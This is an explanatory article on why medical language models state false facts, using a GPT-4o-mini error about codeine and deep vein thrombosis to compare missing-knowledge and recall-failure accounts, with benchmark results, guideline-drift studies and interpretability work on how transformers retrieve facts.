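# Why medical language models get facts wrong, and when supplied text corrects them

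## How a language model answers a medical question, and what counts as a factual error

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models from very large collections of writing and offer them to the public as chatbots. According to OpenAI, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week (*The risks of AI-generated health advice*, 2026). Many of the answers are sound, but some contain false statements about drugs, diseases or treatments, worded as confidently as the rest of the answer.

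Researchers disagree about why models make false statements. A model may never have learned the fact, may have stored it in a form that the question doesn't retrieve, or may be guessing or reasoning badly. Researchers also disagree about how much it helps to give the model a relevant text before it answers.

A single wrong answer shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on a statement built from a large catalogue of medical terms and relations. The statement was that codeine hydrochloride is a contraindicated drug for deep vein thrombosis. Codeine is an opioid painkiller, and a deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. A drug is contraindicated for a condition when people with that condition should not take it. GPT-4o-mini judged the statement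 true, but it is false. Doctors withhold codeine from people with severely slowed breathing, acute asthma or a blocked bowel, but a clot in the leg is not a reason to withhold it. A patient who believed GPT-4o-mini's answer might go without pain relief unnecessarily.

### From prompt to answer

GPT-4o-mini did not look codeine up. Like other language models, it cut the prompt (the text it received) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passed them through a long series of calculations with its weights, the billions of numbers that training had fixed. The output of those calculations is a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

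P(token w comes next) = exp(z_w) / sum of exp(z_v) over all tokens v

The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from all the text before it.

GPT-4o-mini's answer to the codeine statement depended almost entirely on one step, at which "True" had a higher probability than "False". Li and colleagues ran every model at its most deterministic setting, so the most probable token was chosen. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days. If GPT-4o-mini had gone on to explain its answer, the explanation would have continued from the word "True", and the most likely continuation of a wrong answer is a justification of it.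 Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so more text precedes the deciding token, but they generate that token by the same procedure.

A fact in the answer can come from the weights or the prompt, or the model can infer it from what they contain. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. A closed-book test draws only on this knowledge, while an open-book test also includes relevant text in the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the open-book arrangement by using software to search a document collection and paste passages into the prompt. RAG leaves the weights unchanged, whereas training changes them in stages.

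In pretraining, the weights start as random numbers. The training program takes a passage of real text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, with no label to show which sentences are true. A fact that many documents state in many wordings shifts the weights in the same direction many times, while a fact in two obscure papers hardly changes them.

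A pretrained model given the codeine statement might continue with another exam item. Instruction tuning trains it to answer instead. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. Most then have people or programs grade the model's own answers, and adjust the weights again to favour answers that scored well. This training uses far less text than pretraining. It mainly changes which of the possible continuations the model produces, including whether it answers at all when no single answer has a high probability.

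Domain tuning trains a model further on medical material, either by next-token prediction on papers and guidelines or with medical questions and their answers. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Med-PaLM and the openly released Meditron and Med42 among the models made this way. The new text strengthens some medical associations in the weights. It can also alter what the model learned earlier, because the same weights store everything it has learned.

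### Four ways to be wrong

The codeine verdict is a factual error in the plainest sense because it contradicts established medical knowledge, no matter who is asking. An answer can also be inadequate for a patient without containing a factual error.

A chatbot can state a fact that is true in general but doesn't apply to the user. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes chatbots reassuring users that heartburn is usually harmless, which is true, without considering the patient's history. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) measured how often context changes a conversation's risk rating. They had another AI model rate the same ChatGPT conversations twice, once in isolation and once alongside what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk in isolation were rated high-risk with that context.

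An answer can also depart from a text that the model was given. Grounding means basing each statement on supplied text that supports it. If the patient's message reports chest pain and the reply discusses abdominal discomfort, the reply is not grounded. A statement can be true without being grounded, as when a model summarising a guideline adds a correct dose that the guideline does not mention. It can also be grounded but false, as when a model accurately repeats a false statement from an outdated guideline.

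An answer can also omit important information, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* reports that chatbots have answered questions about miscarriage without including the emergency precautions.

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean different subsets of these failures. Kim and colleagues apply it to any misleading medical content, and their categories include flawed chains of reasoning, so a true fact wrongly applied can count. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, define it as output unfaithful to the training data, the supplied context or the truth, which covers false facts and ungrounded statements. But they also describe a severity scale on which omitting a disease scores zero, the worst mark, the same as inventing one. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2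 for Rosacea-Related Information* uses a narrower definition, counting only fabricated references, as a share of all references given.

The definition of an error can affect results more than any difference between models. In that rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 had hallucination rates of 18.2% to 50.0%. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts answers containing unsupported false information. It found none from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and nine from OpenAI's o3 in October 2025. These results are compatible because a model can be reliable about stroke care and still invent journal articles.

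Whether omissions count as errors makes an even larger difference to the measured rate. Williams and colleagues, whose results appear in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency-department visits and found hallucinations in 42% and clinically relevant omissions in 47%. Counting omissions as hallucinations would have put the hallucination rate between 47% and 89%, depending on how many summaries contained both.

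### What the tests measure

Most of the evidence on medical knowledge in language models comes from a few test formats that measure different things.

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. The model has to combine several facts to answer, so a wrong choice doesn't show whether it lacked a fact or combined the facts badly. MedMCQA uses questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, which tend to be shorter and closer to plain recall. PubMedQA is largely a test of reading, because the model is given a research question with the abstract of a paper that addresses it, and answers yes, no or maybe.

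Early results show that the wording of a prompt can substantially change a model's score. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 46.0% on the licensing questions, 44.0% on MedMCQA and 73.2% on PubMedQA when asked for the answer directly. With the same weights and questions, but with five prompts that told it to reason step by step, its PubMedQA score fell to between 55.6% and 66.2%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a score on any benchmark still depends on how the question was asked as well as on what the model has learned.

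True/false judgements of single facts, the format of the codeine item, require little reasoning, but they are a crude test because random guessing gets about half of them right. Scores also depend on the mix of items. Li and colleagues used three false statements for every true one, so a model that always answered "False" would score 75%. Their separate scores for true and false statements are therefore more informative than the total.

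None of these formats resembles the several paragraphs of prose that a patient reads. To score prose, researchers split it into individual claims and check each one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) did this for answers about European heart guidelines. An automatic checker accepted 14,274 claims. Experts then reviewed 100 of these in a blind review, from which the study estimated that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong. The five errors the experts found were small. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another gave a recommendation a stronger class than the guideline does. Checking each claim can reveal small errors that an exam question would not test for, but a simple count of errors gives a threshold that is off by five beats per minute the same weight as an invented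 drug.

A made-up example shows how far the resulting scores can diverge. Suppose someone asks whether a deep vein thrombosis rules out codeine, and a model replies:

1. Codeine is an opioid painkiller.
2. A deep vein thrombosis does not rule it out.
3. The liver turns part of the codeine into morphine.
4. Codeine often causes diarrhoea.
5. It can make you drowsy.

Statement 4 is false, since codeine causes constipation. Suppose also that a physician has listed four points a good answer must contain: the clot does not rule out taking codeine, codeine is dangerous for people with slowed breathing, nobody should combine it with alcohol or sedatives, and codeine causes constipation.

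| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the verdict on the question is right | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Factual precision | True statements among those the model made | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Completeness | Required points that the answer contains | 1 of 4 (25%) |

If the answer contained only statement 2, its factual precision would rise to 100% while its completeness stayed at 25%, so a model can raise its precision just by saying less. If the full answer had statement 2 reversed, repeating GPT-4o-mini's mistake, its accuracy would drop to zero even though three of the five statements would still be true.

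In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini gave highly accurate but only moderately complete answers about cancer pills. Some newer evaluations, such as *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), report each model's error and omission rates separately.

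### How often public chatbots err

Two studies that reached the news in 2026 give very different figures. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long competition at Penn State in autumn 2024, in which 34 participants put real or imagined health concerns to chatbots. Physicians rated 76.2% of the 212 answers accurate.

An answer counted as "accurate" if a single physician gave it a validity score of at least 3 ("average") on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 140 of the answers, so the overall accuracy figure mostly reflects its 73.6%. GPT-4o reached 84.6%, but on only 26 answers. The organisers also offered $1,000 for the submission with the highest harm ratings, which gave some participants a reason to look for bad answers. According to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, the researchers were due to present the work at a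 conference in June 2026. By then, newer models had replaced all four that they tested.

The other study found twice the failure rate. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) in February 2025 and published the results in BMJ Open in April 2026. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). "Problematic" meant the answer could plausibly steer a lay reader towards ineffective treatment or harm.

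Tiller and colleagues chose topics where misinformation is common, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and worded the prompts to strain the models. They concede that this approach may overstate the problem. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots looked much better on closed questions, the kind used in exams and multiple-choice benchmarks.

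Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied ordinary use of ChatGPT, including newer models up to GPT-5.2. They collected 15,555 health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, dating from December 2022 to February 2026. An AI judge rated roughly one in five conversations high-risk. The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in two of the four countries.

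That rating measures risk, though, which depends only partly on false statements. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61, a category that also covers missing safety warnings. In 56, the model had failed to send the user to a professional or had played down the urgency. The rating would not capture harmless factual errors.

Models are also less accurate when talking with people. In an Oxford study from February 2026, GPT-4o and other models identified the medical condition in 95% of test scenarios when the researchers gave them the full description. The figure dropped below 35% when people described the same kind of scenario in conversation, as Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reported. Training more medical knowledge into the models would do little to close that gap.

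### What could have gone wrong with codeine

The codeine error involves no patient and no conversation, only one statement and one verdict. Even so, several accounts fit it.

The relevant knowledge may be missing from the weights, which is an encoding failure. Training text covers the conditions that rule out a drug (its contraindications) less fully than the drug's uses. In *LABEL* (2026), Wikipedia and PubMed together mentioned 29% of the sampled uses but only 16% of the contraindications. Hardly anyone writes down the conditions that do *not* rule out codeine, so to reject a false claim that a condition does, a model needs a fairly complete list of codeine's contraindications or some knowledge of how opioids cause harm.

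Alternatively, the error could be a recall failure, in which the list is stored in the model's weights but the model didn't retrieve it for this question. GPT-4o-mini might have answered "True" to the statement and still have given a correct list of codeine's contraindications, with no mention of clots, if asked an open question.

Alternatively, the model may have lacked reliable knowledge about codeine and relied on a similar association. Medical writing about oestrogen-containing contraceptives often pairs "contraindicated" with "deep vein thrombosis", and the model could have carried that pairing over to codeine, though this is conjecture. A simple habit of saying yes looks unlikely, because in Li and colleagues' closed-book test GPT-4o-mini accepted 74% of the true statements and rejected 87% of the false ones, so if anything it leaned towards "False".

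The answer key could also have been wrong. Li and colleagues made their false statements by replacing the second term of a true fact with another of the same type, then checking that the result was not among the facts they had collected, so "false" here strictly means "absent from the collection". For codeine and clots, the label is consistent with clinical knowledge.

A reference text stating that a clot does not rule out codeine would have answered the question directly, but such statements are rare. An ordinary list of contraindications helps only if the model treats the list as complete and infers from the absence of thrombosis that it is not a contraindication. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this difference between stated and omitted facts. When they used keyword search to choose facts from their collection and added them to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on true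 statements rose from 74% to 99%. Its accuracy on false statements, which the text can usually refute only by omission, rose from 87% to 92%, and it still labelled about one in twelve of them "True".

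## The view that the fact was never properly learned

The simplest explanation of the codeine mistake is that GPT-4o-mini never properly learned the fact. On this view, most factual errors are encoding failures. The fact appeared in the training text too rarely, in too few wordings, or not at all, so the model produced something plausible instead.

Pretraining is likely to leave some facts poorly learned, because each mention of a fact changes the weights only slightly and training on other passages can weaken the association again. The variety of mentions probably matters as well as their number, because a model that has seen a fact in only one sentence may learn to complete that sentence without being able to answer a question about the fact.

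*LABEL* builds on two 2023 studies from outside medicine. Kandpal and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of relevant documents in its training text. Mallen and colleagues showed that models do badly on rarely mentioned people and things unless they can look them up. A related theoretical result, the singleton bound, ties a pretrained model's minimum error rate to the share of facts that occur only once in its training text.

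Medicine has a vast number of rare facts. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US National Library of Medicine catalogue, holds more than 3.8 million concepts and 78 million relations between them, and no textbook covers more than a small fraction of these.

### A true/false test of single facts

The codeine statement comes from the Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset, which Li and colleagues built from the UMLS to test what models know separately from how well they reason. They took medical questions from existing collections, had GPT-4o-mini pick out the key terms, and looked each term up in the UMLS. After removing duplicates and faulty entries, they had 5,820 triplets, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Noonan syndrome, "related to genetic biomarker", SOS1 gene.

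Language models then wrote a sentence pattern for each of about 200 relations, and human experts checked the patterns. Filling a pattern with the original terms gives a true statement, and swapping the object gives three false ones. The finished dataset has 3,000 statements.

Eighteen models from 2023 and 2024 judged the statements closed-book. Two of them, Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B, are medical models made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on medical text. The table gives the average accuracy for each family, in per cent. The last column is the unweighted average of the scores on true and false statements. Any guessing strategy would score about 50 on this measure.

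| Models | True statements | False statements | Overall | Average of true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (3 models) | 69 | 88 | 83 | 78.5 |
| Claude 3 (2) | 78 | 77 | 77 | 77.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 48 | 79 | 71 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3 (4) | 39 | 77 | 68 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 46 | 63 | 59 | 54.5 |
| Phi-3 (3) | 63 | 73 | 70 | 68 |
| Meditron-7B | 74 | 84 | 82 | 79 |
| MeLLaMA-13B | 79 | 85 | 83 | 82 |
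| Always answering "False" | 0 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

Four of the six general families did worse overall than a program that always prints "False". Some individual scores reflect almost nothing but bias towards that answer. Qwen2.5-3B got 68% overall but could barely tell true statements from false ones, accepting 16% of the true ones and 14% of the false ones. Li and colleagues interpret the general lean towards "False" as a sign that models lack the knowledge to confirm a statement. That may be right, but the lean means that overall accuracy on this test measures caution as well as knowledge.

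The two medical models do well on both measures, despite having only 7 and 13 billion weights. The missing-fact view predicts this, because the models were trained on more medical text. But Li and colleagues did not test the untuned Llama 2, so we can't tell how much the extra text helped.

Accuracy also varied with the type of concept in the statement. It was 0.41 for signs and symptoms, 0.55 for hormones, 0.61 for bodily functions, 0.64 for tumours and 0.65 for congenital abnormalities, but 0.93 for clinical drugs and 0.95 for proteins and immunological factors. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to rarity. The symptom items included swallow syncope (fainting on swallowing) and asterixis (a flapping tremor of the hands), and the hormone items included obscure steroids such as fluprednisolone. They counted how often the terms appear in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers,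 and found that the types with low accuracy tended to have low counts.

The figure of 0.41 is too low for rarity alone to explain. Suppose a model knows nothing about symptoms and answers "True" to a share p of the statements, whatever they say. A quarter of the statements are true, so its expected accuracy is:

0.25p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.5p

It would have to answer "True" 68% of the time to score 0.41, but the models lean towards "False" on the test as a whole. A more likely cause, though this is conjecture, is that some statements marked false in the answer key are true. Diseases share symptoms, so a symptom picked at random has a fair chance of belonging to the disease, and Li and colleagues removed a false statement only if it matched a fact in their own collection. The type labels also look unreliable. The codeine statement is listed under "Hormone", although neither codeine nor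 a blood clot is a hormone.

The test was probably also smaller than the dataset. Every overall accuracy in the detailed results is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, which would be expected from 400 statements but not normally from 3,000. If the scores by type come from the same sample, some of them are based on only a few facts.

Li and colleagues also asked whether the models' confidence revealed the gaps. They sorted each open model's answers into 20 bands by confidence and plotted confidence against accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the points fall on a diagonal line. Ministral-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini were overconfident in some bands and underconfident in others. Llama-3.2-3B was near the diagonal at low confidence but moved away from it as confidence rose. Meditron-7B was overconfident between 40%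 and 80% confidence. MeLLaMA-13B had the best curve, which was close to the diagonal from 50% confidence upwards but overconfident below that.

So a user could not have relied on low confidence to flag a fact the model had never learned. The 400 statements were spread over 20 bands, with about 20 in each, so some of the zigzag may be noise, which makes it harder to judge how bad the calibration was.

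### Comparing each drug with itself

Symptoms and proteins differ in more than how often people write about them. *LABEL* makes a tighter comparison by holding the drug constant. For each of 574 drugs, the researchers drew three uses and three contraindications from PrimeKG, a database of medical relations, and checked whether Wikipedia or PubMed abstracts named them. A famous drug has a long article and many papers, but that should help its uses and contraindications alike.

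It didn't help them equally. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. 29% of uses and 16% of contraindications were named, so the odds are 0.29/0.71 = 0.41 and 0.16/0.84 = 0.19, a ratio of a little over two. Calculating the ratio within each drug and pooling the results gives 2.19.

The researchers then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's 2024 family of open models, on five-option questions where guessing earns 20%. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% in the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) to 49.8% in the largest (14 billion), while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size. Off-label uses, for which doctors prescribe a drug without official approval, fell between the two in both accuracy and how often the prose names them. The larger models' extra capacity seems to have helped mainly with facts that people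 write down.

Some models also behaved as if they had a gap in their knowledge. In a harder version of the test that let models decline to answer, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-3.1-8B declined 51% and 68% of the questions about contraindications, but only 22% and 13% of those about uses. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rarely declined and got 64% of the contraindication questions wrong.

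Two other results are hard to explain by counting mentions alone. The drug labels that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires name contraindications about as often as uses, 22.9% against 23.7%. These labels are public, so the training text may well include many of them. Even among facts that Wikipedia names, Qwen2.5-14B got 84% of the uses right but only 40% of the contraindications, though this group included just 40 contraindications. The researchers suggest that articles state a drug's uses up front but leave its warnings in long lists. If so, the way a text presents a fact affects whether a model learns it.

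Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's training text, so the researchers used Wikipedia and PubMed as a substitute, and they accept that they have shown only a correlation. OLMo-2's developers release their training text, so it would be possible to count directly how often each contraindication occurs in it.

### Supplying the facts

If an error comes from a missing fact, supplying that fact should correct the error. Li and colleagues tried this by adding a search step, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.75% to 96.5%. Most of the gain came from true statements, where accuracy rose from 64% to 99%, compared with 92% to 96% on false statements.

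That is close to the best result any search could give. The software searched the same facts that Li and colleagues had used to build the questions, with each triplet written out as a short sentence. A true statement therefore appeared in the collection almost word for word, and GPT-4o only had to match the two. A hospital searching guidelines and journal articles would not have such a collection.

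Of the 16 models tested, only the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost accuracy, falling from 56% to 34.5%. With the retrieved facts, it accepted 96% of the true statements, up from 50%, but it also accepted 86% of the false ones, up from 42%. It seems to have treated any related text as confirmation, whatever the text said, which suggests that supplying a fact helps only a model that can compare the fact with the question.

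*LABEL* reports a similar test with ordinary prose. When a passage named the condition in question, three models of 7 to 8 billion weights gained 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on uses. The models could evidently read warnings as well as they read recommendations, so their closed-book failures are less likely to have come from difficulty with safety language.

Another way to supply a fact is to train the model on it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with current recommendations from the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, whether each recommendation was correct and kept those it rejected. They turned these into training questions, then tested the retrained model on 1,992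 cases in which it had to work out the stage of a cancer. Its accuracy rose from 57.6% to as much as 64.8%. Much larger models without this training scored about the same, with GPT-5.4 at 65.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 67.3%.

The lung cancer cases show that training changed the content of the answers, not only their style. On questions marked against current guidance, the retrained model's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. On an older test with a largely outdated answer key, its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, as expected if it had learned new recommendations in place of old ones.

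Huang and colleagues also wrote the same recommendations into four question formats. Fill-in-the-blank items brought the model to only 61.5%. The best format, which produced the 64.8%, paired several similar patients with one shared list of answers, so the model had to distinguish between closely related recommendations. This is some of the better evidence that a model can be exposed to a fact without learning it properly, though a format that resembles the final test would also have an advantage.

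### Facts that change

A model's weights cannot contain a guideline published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Medical guidance changes constantly, so every model goes out of date unless its developers retrain it or connect it to a search tool.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how often models choose outdated medical recommendations. They collected successive versions of clinical guidelines and had a language model turn the differences into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and either of the other two wrong answers 2.9%. The outdated recommendation therefore made up about 84% of the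 incorrect recommendations it chose, compared with the third expected from random choice among the three. So a model that seems to be missing a fact often still has an older version of it.

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, rather than holding steady up to the cutoff and then dropping, so the cutoff cannot be the whole problem. They suggest that newer guidance has had less time to be mentioned in other texts, which would make outdated knowledge another case of rarity.

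Guan and colleagues may have found no sudden drop at the cutoff because of how their questions were written. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight models showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from research papers, but a decline appeared when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. A language model also wrote Guan and colleagues' questions, which could have hidden a real drop at the cutoff, though this less easily explains the slope before it.

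Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found the same slope using 16,501 questions made from Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question. The models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. All the models had cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoff can't explain the lower scores for the years between 2016 and 2023. The team also searched Dolma, the published training text of OLMo 2, and found that the titles of older reviews occur more often than those of recent ones. This direct count is stronger evidence for the rarity account than a comparison with PubMed.

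Their better-known result is weaker. On 512 questions where the Cochrane verdict had changed, GPT-4o gave the outdated verdict 39.4% of the time, and the eight models ranged from 32.0% to 40.6%. But a model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, or not enough information) would give the outdated one 33% of the time. These figures are therefore hard to distinguish from what models that knew neither the old verdict nor the new one would produce.

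Older guidance is not always easier to recall, either. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, naming its year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance. They seem to have learned many recommendations without learning when each applied. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to training text that mixes material from different periods without showing which version is in force. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on US medical text may similarly default to US conventions in countries with different thresholds and approved drugs.

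Evidence on newly approved drugs is more limited. OncLive (2025) reported that evaluators rated answers from ChatGPT 3.5, whose training text ended in 2021, at an average of 3.38 for general cancer questions and 3.06 for questions about newer treatments. The gap is small, and OpenAI replaced that model long ago.

### How much of the error this explains

Scores on patient cases from after a model's training cutoff give an idea of how much missing knowledge matters in practice. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on the clinical cases in *LiveClin* (2026) that fell within its training period, and nearly 10 points less on later ones. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) graded 38 models on cases from online medical forums, and 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs. Neither drop can be attributed to outdated facts alone, because the older cases may have been in the training data, along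 with the doctors' replies, which would inflate the scores on them.

Yan and colleagues tried to separate the causes by giving six models retrieved medical text for cases from January 2026. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, had scored 15.5% on the full set and 8.7% on the new cases, and retrieval raised its score on the new cases to 15.5%. GPT-5.2 had scored 39.2% on the full set and 36.8% on the new cases, and retrieval raised the latter by only 0.3 points. Missing facts may well explain Qwen3-14B's lower score on the new cases, but they explain little of GPT-5.2's drop, unless the search failed to find the relevant text.

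An audit of each leading model's 100 worst answers supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 sorted the failures by cause, attributing between about 0 and 8% to knowledge gaps and 35% to 48% to failure to account for the patient's circumstances. GPT-4.1 would not reliably detect a knowledge gap that it shared. Still, the difference is large, and the view that models never learned the facts looks much stronger for small models and obscure facts than for the best models on ordinary patients.

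Even a model given the new fact may not use all of it. For each of 1,709 revisions, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Common faults in the responses of Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, included dropped qualifiers and the wrong strength of recommendation. It is not clear that better coverage in the training text would fix either fault.

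Lower accuracy on rare facts does not by itself show that the model never learned them. A fact that few documents mention may leave no trace in the weights, or it may leave a trace too weak for most questions to bring out, which would be a recall failure. In both cases, accuracy falls with rarity and supplying the text corrects the errors. Further training also corrects both, since it can strengthen a weak association as well as create a new one. GPT-4o's rise from 64% to 99% on true statements therefore does not prove that it lacked a third of those facts.

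The near-chance scores on contraindications in *LABEL* are better evidence that a fact is absent. Multiple-choice questions show the model the right answer, and recognising an answer is usually easier than producing it, so even weak knowledge should have raised the score. Yet accuracy never exceeded 27%, when guessing would give 20%. The models tested had at most 14 billion weights, though, and the largest commercial models may store far more facts. Li and colleagues did test GPT-4o, but they used only one sentence pattern for each relation, so a fact that GPT-4o could have stated under a different wording counts as unknown in their results.

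## The view that the fact is stored but not reached

The codeine mistake could also have been a recall failure, in which GPT-4o-mini had stored the drug's real contraindications but did not retrieve them when given the statement. Researchers have looked for such failures by tracing models' internal calculations and by asking them for the same fact in several forms.

### How a model retrieves a drug's class

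Take the prompt "Codeine belongs to the class of", which a model should continue with "opioids". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it calculates how much weight to give the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mix of their contents. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately, without access to the others. Each part adds its result to the vector:

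vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the scores for the next token.

A feed-forward block can store a fact as a link between two patterns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which one large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron, so that activating the first activates the other. A neuron here is a single number that the block calculates while computing its output. Real models, however, represent far more features than they have neurons, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) notes, so each feature is spread over many neurons.

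The best-known account of how a model retrieves a stored fact comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied general facts, such as who owns Beats Music, in two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Applied to codeine, their account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks enrich the vector at the last token of "codeine" with many things associated with the drug, such as "opioid", "cough" and "constipation".
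2. Attention carries the requested relation, "belongs to the class of", to the last position in the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last position extracts the attribute that fits the relation, "opioid", from the enriched vector.

Geva and colleagues tested this by disabling parts of the calculation. Switching off early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words in the subject's vector by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, mainly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, evidence that the relation arrives before the attribute. Extraction also involves selecting the answer from many candidates, since just before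 it the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the tokens readable from the subject's vector.

The analysis covered only questions that the models answered correctly, so it shows where recall could fail but not that it does. Enrichment fails if no weights link codeine to opioids, which is an encoding failure. It might also fail if the links exist but the prompt uses a name that activates them weakly, such as an unfamiliar brand name. The model might fail to pass on the relation if the question expresses it in unusual words. Extraction might pick the wrong attribute if a stronger association, such as one between "contraindicated" and "deep vein thrombosis", outweighs the right one. All but the first would be recall failures.

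Later work kept the outline but assigned the steps to different parts of the model. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied models up to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They found that attention often passes on the subject itself ("France"), and a late feed-forward block then turns it into the answer ("Paris"). The final layer also lowers the probability of correct answers and favours common tokens. This might make the model get an answer wrong when the correct one was only slightly more probable than the alternatives, though they describe the effect as a loss of confidence and not as a source of errors.

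Enrichment also happens in different places in different model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed that early feed-forward blocks matter most in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more. So the 2023 account is reasonable in general, but its details may not hold for a given current model. Nobody outside the companies can run these experiments on closed models such as GPT-5.

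### Drugs and diseases inside the layers

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for knowledge of drug groups inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama. A typical question was whether ergotamine or Araldite is a vasoconstrictor (a drug that narrows blood vessels). Llama answered 90% of these questions correctly and OpenBioLLM 92%, though some wrong options were easy to rule out, since Araldite is a glue.

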